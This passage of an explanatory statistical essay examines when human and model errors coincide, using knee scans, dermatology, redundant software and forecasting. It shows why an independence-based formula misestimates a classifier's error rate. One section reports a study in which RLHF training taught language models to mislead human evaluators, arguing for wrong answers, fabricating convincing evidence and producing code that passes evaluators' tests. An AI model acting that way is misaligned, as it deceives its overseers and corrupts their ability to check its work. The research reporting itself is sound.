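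The following table varies the person's error rate on the hard group and keeps everything else fixed. The model's true error rate is 10.5% in every row.

| Person's error rate on hard cases | Person's overall error rate | Weight of the hard group | Formula's estimate of e_M |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.0% | 10.0% | 10.5% |
| 20% | 6.5% | 6.9% | 8.8% |
| 35% | 8.0% | 3.6% | 7.0% |
| 50% | 9.5% | 0% | 5.0% |
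| 70% | 11.5% | −5.2% | 2.1% |

In the top row, the person finds the hard cases no harder than the others, and the formula is exact. In the bottom row, the person is wrong more often than right on the hard cases, so those cases have a negative weight. If the model gets worse on them, its estimated error rate falls.

The same result explains the calculation with injured and healthy knees. Injured knees are 10% of the scans, but they get only 4.4% of the weight in the estimate because the radiologist misses 30% of them. The classifier's high error rate on injuries therefore barely affects the estimate.

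A hospital that can identify the hard group, and knows the radiologist's error rate in each group, could apply the formula to each group separately and weight the results by each group's share of cases. This works in the middle rows of the table, but the estimates are less precise. If the radiologist errs on 35% of the hard cases and the sample contains 100 of them, the standard error of the classifier's estimated error rate on that group is about 17 percentage points. If the radiologist errs on 50% of the hard cases, the method fails and those cases need true labels.

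Amin and colleagues' restriction to confident cases removes a hard group only if people recognise it as hard, and confidence can be a poor guide to difficulty. In *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones*, Groh, Badri and colleagues (2024) asked 389 board-certified dermatologists and 459 primary-care physicians to diagnose skin diseases from photographs. Most left their confidence at the default of 50%. Among those who changed it, the correlation between confidence and accuracy was only 0.14 to 0.17. The task was unusually hard, with no patient history and 46 possible diseases, so doctors may judge their own accuracy better in ordinary practice. But when confidence is this weakly related to accuracy, keeping only the confident cases would leave many of the hard ones in.

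### Artefacts as hidden groups

An **artefact** is a feature of the input that sways the judgement but is not evidence for the true label. Cases that contain the artefact form a group like any other, but usually nobody has recorded which cases belong to it.

Suppose that 5% of healthy knee scans have a shadow that resembles a torn ligament. The radiologist and the classifier each raise a false alarm on 40% of the scans with the shadow and 2% of those without it, independently within each group. Of 10,000 healthy scans, each misreads 390, and both misread about 84. If their errors were independent across all healthy scans, both would misread only about 15. These scans all have the same true label, so the shadow makes the errors dependent even given the label. The formula therefore gives the classifier an error rate of 2.4%, when the true rate is 3.9%.

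On injured knees, the same shadow pushes both the person and the model towards the right answer for a bad reason. Both miss fewer injuries when the shadow is present, which also makes the covariance of their errors positive. An artefact therefore produces shared errors for either label if it sways the person and the model in the same direction, and a negative covariance for that label if it sways them in opposite directions.

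An artefact that affects only the human or only the classifier adds no covariance between their errors. For example, a classifier might learn to associate a hospital's stamp in the corner of an image with disease, while radiologists ignore it. The stamp would raise the classifier's error rate but leave the radiologists' unchanged, so the between-group covariance would be zero. Showing that an artefact causes shared errors therefore requires testing whether it misleads people as well as the model.

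Researchers who combine several AI labels face the same difficulty. Egami and Shin (2026), in *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels*, point out that if the labels are independent given only the true label, they cannot share any source of error, such as documents that are hard for every language model to annotate. The paper instead assumes that the labels are independent given both the true label and observed features of the text, such as its length and style. This divides the cases into much finer groups, but it helps only if the features capture whatever makes the errors coincide. A shadow that is neither recorded nor reflected in any measured feature still makes errors coincide within the groups, so the within-group covariance stays above zero.

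### When every case has its own difficulty

Dividing the cases ever more finely ends with each case as its own group. Let h(x) be the probability that the person errs on case x and m(x) the probability that the model does. If neither affects the other, their errors on a single case are independent, and the joint error rate is

q = e_H·e_M + Cov(h(x), m(x)),

where the covariance runs over the cases. A trained classifier normally gives the same answer every time it receives the same image, so m(x) is either 0 or 1. Its error on a given image is then a constant and cannot covary with anything, and all of c comes from differences between cases.

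The "noise-like" mistakes in Amin and colleagues' defence of independence correspond to a constant h(x), which makes the covariance zero whichever scans the classifier gets wrong. If h(x) tends to be higher on the scans the classifier gets wrong, the covariance is positive.

In Groh and colleagues' experiment, the chance of a human error varied from image to image. The dermatologists included the right diagnosis among their first three suggestions 38% of the time, and the main analysis had an average of about seven of their readings per image. If every image had been equally hard, all seven readings would have missed the diagnosis on only about 4% of images, but on 23% of images no dermatologist named the right disease. A constant h(x) would guarantee that human and classifier errors coincide no more often than chance. Varying human difficulty removes that guarantee, but it does not by itself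 produce shared errors, because the classifier could fail on different images.

The mathematics comes from software engineering. In the 1980s, engineers hoped to make critical systems safer by having separate teams write several versions of a program, on the assumption that the versions would fail independently. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, developed a probability model of coincident errors between such versions. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, explain it with a difficulty function θ(x), the probability that a randomly chosen program fails on input x. Two programs written separately both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, this gives

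probability that both fail = (average θ)² + variance of θ.

Because a variance cannot be negative, the programs fail together at least as often as they would if their failures were independent. The two rates are equal only if every input is equally difficult.

Littlewood and colleagues give an example in which every program handles the same 99% of inputs correctly, and the chance of failure on the remaining inputs ranges from 10% to 70%. A randomly chosen program fails on 0.58% of inputs. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together on 0.0034% of inputs. The actual figure is 0.37%, about 110 times as high, because all the failures fall on the same few inputs. The two programs disagree on only 0.42% of inputs, which is less than the error rate of either, so the independence formula would give a negative error rate.

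Experiments have found an effect in the direction the model predicts. John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 versions of a program written separately and ran them on a million test cases. According to Littlewood and colleagues, simultaneous failures were far more common than independence would predict, and the evidence against independence was overwhelming. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports that programs written by language models also fail together on the same inputs. Versions from the same model fail more similarly on difficult inputs, such as those at the limits of the permitted range.

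Eckhardt and Lee's model draws both programs from one population, so the same inputs are difficult for both. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extends the model by giving each development method its own difficulty function, which better describes a person and a classifier. The covariance between the two functions then replaces the variance of the single function, as in the expression for q above. This covariance can be negative, and the versions then fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (2026) extends this possibility to programs written by language models, but notes that experimental evidence on deliberately diverse methods is scarce.

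For two methods' failures to be negatively correlated, the cases that are harder than average for one must tend to be easier than average for the other. *Exploring Resiliency to Natural Image Corruptions in Deep Learning using Design Diversity* (2023), which applies the theory to image classifiers, says that methods with different difficulty functions will have negatively correlated failures, which is too strong. In the example with 10% hard cases, the person's error rates were 5% on easy cases and 50% on hard ones, and the model's were 5% and 60%. The difficulty functions differ, but the covariance is positive because the same group is hard for both. Littlewood and colleagues saw no way to justify assuming a negative covariance for real software. The assumption may be more plausible for a person and a classifier, since they probably differ more than two teams of programmers do, but the covariance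 would have to be measured.

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, measured both parts of the covariance for language models. They collected 2.51 million answers from 15 models to questions that call for rough numerical estimates, and recorded how many orders of magnitude each answer was off. After they subtracted the average error for each question and run, the remaining errors in a model's answers to the same question in the same run were almost uncorrelated (between −0.010 and 0.032). Across all the questions, however, errors had a correlation of 0.906 between two answers from the same model and 0.591 between answers from two different models. Answers that were independent given the question were strongly dependent overall because the models erred by a similar amount in the same direction on some questions.

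These correlations are based on the sizes of numerical errors, not counts of wrong labels, and no people took part, so they cannot be used in the formula for a radiologist and a classifier. Fortuna and Bertalanič do not name a cause. Similar training text, question wording and mistakes in the answer key could all contribute, although removing the 5.5% of questions with suspect answers changed the models' shared error by only about 5%.

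### Skin tone in dermatology

Patients with certain skin tones may form a subpopulation that is hard for both doctors and classifiers. Many studies have measured whether accuracy varies with skin tone for either doctors or classifiers. Researchers usually sort skin by the Fitzpatrick scale, from type I (lightest) to type VI (darkest).

In Groh and colleagues' experiment, dermatologists' leading diagnosis was correct for 27% of images, and primary-care physicians' for 14%. Dermatologists were five percentage points less accurate on dark skin (types V and VI) than on lighter skin, and primary-care physicians were three points less accurate. The gap for dermatologists was much wider for some diseases, reaching 20 points for Lyme disease and 18 points for atopic dermatitis, a common form of eczema.

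Ding, Chin and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy in dermatology across skin tones*, reviewed 16 studies of doctors and medical students. Accuracy was lower on darker skin in 11 studies, higher in three and no different in two. They rate the certainty of this evidence as very low, partly because the studies varied widely and few used real clinical cases. The direction of the difference also depended on the disease. For tinea versicolor, a fungal infection that changes the skin's pigment, some studies found equal or higher accuracy on darker skin, perhaps because the change is easier to see there.

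In several studies, AI systems were less accurate on darker skin, as people were in most of the human studies. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Applications on a Diverse Skin Image Set* tested four applications, including ChatGPT, with 34 images for each of three ranges of skin tone. Together they were right 25.0% of the time on types I and II, 22.1% on types III and IV, and 18.4% on types V and VI. With so few images, a difference this size could easily be chance. *Exploring the Diagnostic Capability of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology*, a review, describes a larger test of ChatGPT-4o on 324 images with diagnoses confirmed by biopsy. The system was significantly less accurate at identifying melanoma in types III to VI than in lighter skin. Ding and colleagues likewise found studies in which people were less accurate on skin cancers in darker skin.

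These results make a positive between-group covariance plausible for skin cancer, but they come from different studies that used different images. None of those studies measured how often a doctor and a classifier were wrong about the same patient.

Groh and colleagues tested doctors and their own classifier on the same images, and only the doctors had an accuracy gap between skin tones. The classifier was right on 47% of images, with very similar accuracy across skin types. Its difference in the product is therefore close to zero, so skin tone contributes almost nothing to the error covariance between those doctors and that classifier. They may still share errors for other reasons, such as images that were unclear on any skin.

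When a doctor and a classifier are both a few percentage points less accurate on darker skin, this adds little covariance between their errors. Suppose a third of patients have dark skin, and the doctor and the classifier are each about five points less accurate on them. The between-group covariance is then 1/3 × 2/3 × 0.05 × 0.05, or about 0.0006. For a two-way question on which the doctor errs 10% of the time, this lowers the formula's estimate of the classifier's error rate by only 0.14 percentage points. A five-point gap can therefore matter a great deal to patients with dark skin while barely changing the overall disagreement rate.

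The effect grows with the product of the two accuracy gaps. If both the doctor and the classifier were 18 points less accurate on dark skin, as the dermatologists were in diagnosing atopic dermatitis, the covariance would be about 0.007 and the estimate would fall by 1.8 points.

Errors can also coincide more in some groups than in others. On the lightest skin, the four applications agreed with one another little more than expected by chance, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.04 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement). Kappa was 0.43 on types III and IV and 0.40 on types V and VI. More correct answers cannot explain the higher agreement on darker skin, because the applications were right less often there. Comparing error rates between groups would miss this dependence, which is part of the within-group covariance.

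## How training and advice make a model's errors and a person's errors alike

Hard cases alone can make a person's and a model's errors coincide, but people and models often influence each other too. Developers train classifiers on labels that people supplied and reward language models for answers that people approve, and hospitals show doctors a model's answer before the doctors decide. Each practice can make errors coincide more often than difficulty alone would.

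### Learning from human labels

During training, a classifier receives labelled cases, such as scans, and adjusts until its answers match the labels as closely as possible. Nothing in the data marks which labels are wrong. Mistakes caused by lapses of attention fall on scans of every kind, so most labels on similar scans are still right and the classifier learns the right answer. But if the labeller makes the same mistake whenever a scan looks a certain way, the classifier learns the mistake.

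Suppose knee scans come in 100 equally common kinds, which the classifier can tell apart, and all scans of one kind have the same true label. Ten of the kinds contain a misleading shadow. A radiologist labels 1,000 scans of each kind, and the classifier learns the label the radiologist gave most often to each kind. Both then read new scans, on which the radiologist errs as often as before. The table shows four ways the radiologist could err on 10% of scans overall.

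| Radiologist's error rate, shadowed scans | Radiologist's error rate, other scans | Model error rate e_M | Joint error rate q | Disagreement rate d | Independence formula's estimate of e_M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| 37% | 7% | 0% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| 64% | 4% | 10% | 6.4% | 7.2% | −3.5% |
| 100% | 0% | 10% | 10% | 0% | −12.5% |

In the top row, the errors are random. About 100 of the 1,000 labels for each kind are wrong, but the classifier learns the majority label, so it makes no errors. In the bottom row, the errors are fully systematic, and the classifier reproduces all of them. The change between these rows is abrupt. A radiologist who misreads 37% of the shadowed scans trains a classifier that reads them all correctly, while one who misreads 64% trains a classifier that misreads them all.

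With fewer labels, random errors average out less well. If the radiologist labelled only three scans of each kind, two or more of the three labels would be wrong for 2.8% of kinds, and the classifier would err on those. But the radiologist's lapses on new scans would still be independent of the classifier's errors, so the formula would correctly give the classifier's error rate as 2.8%. Comparing the radiologist and the classifier on the training scans would be a mistake, because a large classifier can memorise individual labels and so repeat even the random errors.

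Having several labellers helps only with habits peculiar to one of them. If most radiologists misread the shadow, their combined labels are wrong too, and the classifier will share that error even with radiologists who labelled none of its training scans.

This matters for Amin and colleagues' Lemma 1 because they apply it to a model that learns from human answers. Their system contains two models. The "complementary" model trains on true labels and specialises in cases where the person is unsure. The "aligned" model trains to match the person's answers in cases where the person is confident. In their admissions simulation, training also gives more weight to cases where the person is more confident, so a confident mistake counts for more than a hesitant one.

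The lemma is hard to reconcile with the aligned model's training, which aims for no disagreement with the person at all. If the person is usually right and the two sets of errors are independent, the disagreement rate can't fall below the person's error rate. To get below it, the model must repeat some of the person's errors, so the errors are no longer independent and the lemma no longer applies. If the lemma did apply, a model that is always right would have the lowest disagreement rate, so training a model to match the person would train it to be right.

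This happens with random label errors, the only kind in Amin and colleagues' admissions simulation. By default, the simulated decision-maker is never wrong in the high-confidence region, so the aligned model has no mistakes to learn.

Language models learn mostly from text that people wrote, and they may inherit errors from it. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast the answers to yes-or-no questions that had already been settled on the forecasting website Metaculus. Spiro then compared the models' average error on each of five topics with the average error of Metaculus users on questions settled before ChatGPT launched in November 2022. The two sets of errors had a correlation of 0.87 across the topics. On technology, both the models and the users gave probabilities about 25 points too high. The users could not have copied ChatGPT,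 so Spiro infers that the models learned existing human biases.

The evidence for this is thin, because it covers only five topics and the correlation falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.053). Spiro also measured both sets of errors against the same outcomes. If unusually few of the technology events happened, by chance, both the models and the users would look too optimistic about technology even if neither had learned from the other.

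### Selection by human approval

Developers also train models by having people rate outputs and rewarding whatever the raters accept. This removes errors raters notice. An error they miss earns the same reward as a right answer, so it stays or becomes more common.

Even if approval training only removed errors, it would increase the covariance. The classifier that errs on 150 of 1,000 scans shares 50 of those errors with the radiologist. If training removes the other 100, which the radiologist would notice, the classifier's error rate falls from 15% to 5%, while the joint error rate stays at 5%. Independence would now imply a joint error rate of 0.5% instead of 1.5%, so the covariance rises from 0.035 to 0.045. The radiologist shares all the classifier's remaining errors. The disagreement rate is 5%, and the independence formula puts the classifier's error rate at an impossible −6.25%.

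Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, found a worse outcome, in which training hardly reduced the number of errors but made them more convincing. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers usually first train a reward model to predict which outputs people will approve, then train the language model to score well on it.

In one task, the language model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, ten students had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct, and could run their own tests on it. Wen and colleagues used 250 questions for each task and compared outputs before and after training. They trained the question-answering model in two ways, once with a reward model based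 on ratings of similar answers and once with a reward model based on general preferences between chatbot replies.

| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of similar answers | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
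| Programming, simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three set-ups while correctness barely changed. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in question difficulty cannot explain the increase. Accepting a wrong output is a joint error, and joint errors on these questions rose by 50–62%. In the question-answering task, evaluators shared fewer than half of the model's errors before training and about two thirds after.

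The errors that remained were harder to spot. Before training, wrong programs typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote. Afterwards, some passed all of an evaluator's tests, and the code was harder to read. On the questions, the trained model argued more consistently for wrong answers and made up more convincing evidence. Wen and colleagues also trained models using correctness itself as the reward. Those models became more accurate, and their wrong outputs misled evaluators far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward, not training in general, made the errors harder to spot.

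The evaluators did not put in less effort on the trained models' outputs, but they worked under time limits and might have caught more errors with more time. The language models had seven billion parameters, which is small by current standards. In the programming task, the model was rewarded for passing two simple tests, which Wen and colleagues chose to imitate how their evaluators judged programs, so this result is less direct evidence about human approval than the other two.

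If raters approve more wrong answers after training, the formula that estimates a model's accuracy from approval rates also becomes unreliable. Suppose a model is right half the time before and after training, and raters always approve 80% of its right answers. If they approve 41.0% of wrong answers before training and 65.1% afterwards, overall approval rises from 60.5% to about 72.6%. A tester who still uses the old approval rates for right and wrong answers would wrongly conclude that accuracy had risen from 50% to 81%. The tester has to measure both rates again, with true labels, after each round of training.

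### Adopting the model's mistakes

A person who sees the model's answer before deciding may switch to it. Switching removes a human error if the model is right but creates a joint error if the model is wrong. Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated recommendations despite contrary evidence, and several researchers have measured it by deliberately giving people wrong advice.

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

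These gaps imply a large covariance between the model's errors and the person's. The covariance equals e_M(1 − e_M) times the difference between the person's error rates on the cases the model gets wrong and on those it gets right. With 30% of suggestions wrong, that is 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.599, or about 0.126, for the inexperienced readers and 0.077 for the very experienced ones. If inexperienced readers followed a system that erred on only 5% of mammograms to the same extent, the covariance would be about 0.028. Some of the gap could also come from the mammograms themselves, since comparing right and wrong suggestions does not show how the readers would have done without any.

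Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) describes a study by Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods of 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses. Each participant rated their concern about ten patients from 0 to 10, with an AI prediction of whether the patient would soon need emergency care, AI notes on the relevant data, both, or neither. According to the university, accurate predictions improved performance by 50% to 60%, and the most inaccurate ones worsened it by over 100%. Notes that contradicted a wrong prediction did little to help. The comparison with unaided judgements suggests that wrong advice itself did harm. However, the percentages describe changes in a score based on the concern ratings, so we cannot convert them into a joint error rate.

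Doctors who know that AI advice can be wrong can still be misled by it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan, who had all completed 20 hours of training that included evaluating AI output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could choose whether to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the physicians received unaltered recommendations, and the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The group given errors made the correct leading diagnosis 76.1% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the group given unaltered advice.

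This average understates the harm in the cases with planted errors, because half of the second group's cases came with unaltered advice. If its physicians did as well as the first group on those three cases, they were right on only about 62% of the cases with planted errors. The trial had no group without advice, so some of the difference may come from losing good advice rather than from following bad advice.

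The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong advice pushed diagnostic accuracy below its baseline. The review also states that correct advice made an accurate decision ten times as probable. That figure is probably an odds ratio, because a tenfold increase in probability is possible only if baseline accuracy was 10% or lower. The review also reports that junior doctors and non-specialists agree with wrong AI answers more often than others do. These two groups may also benefit most from good advice. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, suggested diagnoses helped less-experienced physicians but not specialists, and the gains shrank markedly when a model's responses were biased.

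### Evidence that advice does not always spread errors

Spiro also looked for signs that forecasters had absorbed the errors of language models, and found none. For 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch, Spiro compared the users' combined forecast from before November 2022 with the first one after 1 February 2023. The forecasts moved towards the language models' answers, with a correlation of 0.20, but they also moved towards the true outcomes, as forecasts should when new information arrives. After Spiro accounted for that, the remaining movement towards the models' answers was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The estimate was 0.023, or 0.23 points of movement for every ten points between the forecast and the models' answer.

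This result is weak evidence against adoption. If the true pull was as large as the estimate, the test had only a 23% chance of detecting it. The users were also skilled forecasters who were much more accurate than the models, so they had little reason to defer to the models. Spiro collected the models' answers in 2025 from systems that did not exist in February 2023, so the test could find adoption only if earlier chatbots made similar errors. The data also did not show who had consulted a chatbot. In the medical experiments, by contrast, the researchers offered or displayed advice for each case. The two kinds of evidence are compatible if people adopt errors mainly when they see a wrong answer and cannot easily check it.

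### Judgements before and after advice

A person who receives advice can judge each case twice, once before seeing the model's answer and once after. The person's errors before and after advice can have very different covariances with the model's errors, even if the person is equally accurate both times.

The radiologist errs on 100 of 1,000 scans and the classifier errs independently on 150, with 15 joint errors. Only the classifier is wrong on 135 scans, and only the radiologist is wrong on 85. Suppose the radiologist switches to the wrong answer on 40% of the 135 scans, or 54, and accepts the classifier's correction on 60% of the 85, or 51.

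| | Before advice | After advice |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist wrong | 100 | 103 |
| Both wrong | 15 | 69 |
| Disagreements | 220 | 115 |
| Error correlation φ | 0 | 0.49 |
| Independence formula's estimate of e_M | 15% | 1.5% |

The radiologist's error rate hardly changes, because the harm from bad advice nearly cancels the benefit from good advice. But joint errors more than quadruple, and disagreements fall by almost half. A hospital that logs only final answers would estimate the classifier's error rate at a tenth of its true value.

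Both the disagreement rate and the human error rate in the independence formula must therefore come from judgements made before advice. The knee-scan calculations used the radiologists' unaided answers for this reason. Amin and colleagues also define their lemma for the person's own judgement, which they keep separate from the final decision. In their model, a confident person ignores the AI, so the person's own judgement and final decision are the same in the region where the lemma applies. If advice sways confident people too, a log of final decisions cannot replace a record of their own judgements, even in that region.

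The identity d = e_H + e_M − 2q and the bounds that follow from it hold both before and after advice, but all the human figures must come from the same stage. If the radiologist always adopts the classifier's answer, final disagreement is zero. If the hospital combines this with the radiologist's 10% error rate from before advice, the bounds put the classifier's error rate at exactly 10%, when it is 15%. The radiologist's final error rate is also 15%, and using it in the bounds gives the correct result. If raters will see the model's answers when they judge them in practice, the approval formula needs approval rates that testers measured under that condition.

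Whether to calculate the team's error from the radiologist's answer before or after advice depends on how the final decision is made. If the radiologist makes it, the team's error rate is the radiologist's error rate after advice. If a rule combines the radiologist's answer with the classifier's, the relevant covariance is between the classifier's errors and the errors in whichever radiologist's answer the rule uses. A rule that uses the answer given after advice counts some of the classifier's evidence twice.

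Recording a person's answer before showing them the model's advice keeps that advice from influencing the answer, but advice on earlier cases still can. A radiologist who has worked with a classifier for a year may have picked up some of its tendencies, and would then share more of its errors even when reading alone.

Errors can also pass from advice back into training. If the hospital in the example trains its next classifier on the final answers, 103 of the 1,000 labels will be wrong, and 69 of those will repeat the old classifier's errors. If it instead used the answers given before advice, 100 labels would be wrong, but only 15 would repeat the old classifier's errors.

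## How often people and models fail on the same cases

To measure how often a person and a model err on the same cases, researchers need true labels for a sample of cases that both have judged. They have done this for everyday photographs, AI-generated pictures and forecasts, and the errors usually coincided more often than they would if they were independent. The excess was often modest and varied a great deal between tasks, but even a modest excess can make the independence formula's results badly wrong.

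### Four measures from one table

In the example where the radiologist errs on 10% of scans, the classifier on 15% and both on 5%, 1,000 scans divide like this:

| | Classifier right | Classifier wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist right | 800 | 100 |
| Radiologist wrong | 50 | 50 |

The joint error rate q is 0.05, and the error correlation φ, which takes account of how often each party errs, is 0.33.

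The **odds ratio** is the classifier's odds of error on the scans the radiologist gets wrong, divided by its odds of error on the scans the radiologist gets right. The first odds are 50 to 50, or 1, and the second are 100 to 800, or 0.125, so the odds ratio is 8. If their errors were independent, it would be 1.

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced **error consistency** (κ) to compare people with image-recognition networks. It applies Cohen's kappa, an established measure of agreement between raters, to whether each answer is right or wrong, and ignores which wrong answer someone gave. The formula is

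κ = (observed overlap − expected overlap) / (1 − expected overlap),

where the overlap is the share of cases that both get right or both get wrong. In the example, the observed overlap is 85%. Independence predicts 0.90 × 0.85 + 0.10 × 0.15 = 78%, so κ = 0.07 / 0.22 = 0.32.

With two possible answers, the overlap is one minus the disagreement rate. κ is then the proportion by which the disagreement rate, here 15%, falls below the 22% expected if errors were independent. κ equals φ when the two error rates are equal and is closer to zero than φ when they differ.

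Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) offer another way to interpret κ in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*. Suppose one judge copies the other's outcome, right or wrong, on a fixed share of cases and is otherwise right or wrong independently. κ equals the share copied if both judges are equally accurate; otherwise, it equals that share multiplied by a factor that depends on the mismatch in their accuracy. In the example, the classifier would have to copy the radiologist on 39% of scans to produce a κ of 0.32. This percentage describes the strength of the dependence and does not imply copying, since blurred scans could produce the same table.

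Two judges who reason identically and err only through random lapses would have a κ of zero, so Geirhos and colleagues' further claim that a κ of zero implies different strategies is too strong.

### Unequal error rates and small samples

φ and κ can reach 1 only if the person and the model err equally often. Otherwise, whoever errs more must make some errors alone. If the person errs less often than the model, the largest possible φ is

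√(e_H(1 − e_M) / (e_M(1 − e_H))),

and if the person errs more often, the two error rates swap places. The table shows the limits for a radiologist who errs on 10% of scans.

| Classifier's error rate | Largest possible φ | Largest possible κ |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.30 | 0.17 |
| 10% | 1 | 1 |
| 15% | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| 30% | 0.51 | 0.41 |

In the top row, the radiologist shares all of the classifier's errors, yet κ is only 0.17. κ can therefore be low even when one party shares all of the other's errors, if the other is much more accurate. Klein and colleagues prove that κ is zero whenever exactly one of the two never errs. The odds ratio does not have this limit and would be infinite in this row, because the classifier never errs alone.

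They recommend testing people on images they classify correctly half the time, because κ then equals the share copied, whatever the model's accuracy. This may suit a laboratory experiment, but on a two-way question with human accuracy of 50%, disagreement gives no information about the model's error rate.

Small samples also make κ hard to estimate precisely. Klein and colleagues calculate a confidence interval by repeatedly resampling the cases with replacement and recalculating κ. In simulations with a true κ of 0.5, the 95% interval was still about 0.2 wide with 400 cases, and it was wider when the judges were nearly always right or nearly always wrong. In those conditions, small samples also tended to give κ values that were too low, because some resamples contained no errors by one of the judges and so had a κ of zero.

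For the radiologist and the classifier, a standard approximation gives a 95% interval for κ of about 0.24 to 0.40 with 1,000 scans. With 200 scans, the interval would be 0.13 to 0.50, so the independence formula could understate the classifier's error by about 4 to 14 percentage points, even if the hospital knew both error rates exactly.

### Photographs and distorted images

Geirhos and colleagues compared 16 standard image-recognition networks with people who had classified the same pictures into 16 categories, such as cars and chairs. In the largest experiment, ten people each saw 1,280 pictures for a fifth of a second. The pictures combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. Geirhos and colleagues also tested CORnet-S, a network designed to resemble the visual system of primates. The average κ for several kinds of pair was:

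| Pair | κ |
|---|---|
| Two people | 0.331 |
| A person and AlexNet, a network from 2012 | 0.080 |
| A person and ResNet-50, a standard network | 0.068 |
| A person and CORnet-S | 0.066 |
| ResNet-50 and CORnet-S | 0.711 |

People shared far more errors with one another than with any of these networks. If a classifier had a κ of 0.07 with the radiologist in the two-answer example, the independence formula would estimate its error rate at about 13% instead of the true 15%. With a κ of 0.33, the typical value between two people, the estimate would be about 6%.

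But pictures that set shape against texture are designed to expose differences in how people and networks see, and the results for other pictures varied more. For line drawings, κ between people and networks was again close to zero. For silhouettes it was higher, and it rose with the network's accuracy on ordinary photographs. People were right on 75% of the silhouettes and the networks on 54%, and with those averages the highest possible κ was 0.56. Only two people classified the ordinary photographs, and both they and the networks were usually right, so there were few errors to compare.

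Klein and colleagues calculated confidence intervals for a later benchmark that compared 52 models with people on 17 kinds of distorted image, typically with four to six people per kind. The general difference between people and machines held up, but many differences between models were not statistically significant. A ranking of models by how closely their errors resemble human errors may therefore depend heavily on chance.

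Kerrigan and colleagues used a different measure, conditional mutual information, and found little dependence between human and model labels on small photographs and more on distorted ones. This measure compares the labels that the person and the model chose, so it also depends on whether they chose the same wrong label. It leaves out any dependence that arises because some classes are harder than others for both.

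In a second check, Kerrigan and colleagues compared the average probability that a network gave to the correct label on all images of a class with the average on only the images that a person had labelled correctly. Under conditional independence, the two averages should match. They nearly matched for the small photographs. For the distorted images, the networks tended to give the correct label a higher probability when the person was right, especially at high distortion.

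Part of the increase in mutual information with distortion may come from the estimation method. With 16 classes, there are 4,096 combinations of true label, human label and model label, but only about 7,200 human answers at each level of distortion. Estimates from relative frequencies are too high when there are so few answers per combination, and heavier distortion spreads the errors over more combinations. The second check is less vulnerable to this problem and its result is in the same direction, so some real dependence is likely.

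### Real and AI-generated evidence

*Can You Trust What You See?* (Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef, 2026) measured right-or-wrong correlations directly. The study asked 136 people and four multimodal language models to say whether pictures were real photographs or AI-generated. The pictures showed the kind of evidence people submit in civil disputes, such as damaged cars and spoiled food. The set contained 200 real photographs and 1,200 synthetic ones from six image generators. Each person judged 20 pictures, and each model judged all 1,400.

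Tan and colleagues calculated correlations over 999 images with usable answers from at least one person and every model. The correlations ranged from 0.26 to 0.34 between people and individual models, and from 0.66 to 0.84 between pairs of models. All four models missed the same 38.8% of the synthetic images on which every model gave a verdict, compared with 9.9% if their errors had been independent.

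They describe human and model errors as "largely uncorrelated", but the independence formula fails at a correlation of this size. The participants erred on 35.2% of their judgements and Gemini-3-Flash, the most accurate model, on 36.2%. If φ is 0.30 at those error rates, the person and the model disagree on 32.1% of images. From that, the formula estimates the model's error rate at −10%. The estimate is so far off because, when people err this often, disagreement rises by only about 0.3 percentage points for each percentage point of model error.

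Much of the correlation seems to come from the image generators. The table shows the share of each generator's pictures that people and models failed to recognise as synthetic.

| Image generator | Missed by people | Missed by models, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro-Image | 51.5% | 94.1% |
| Flux-2-Max | 49.0% | 80.2% |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 47.5% | 85.2% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Image | 37.6% | 59.7% |
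| Hunyuan-Image-3.0 | 16.9% | 13.6% |
| Qwen-Image-Plus | 7.0% | 2.4% |

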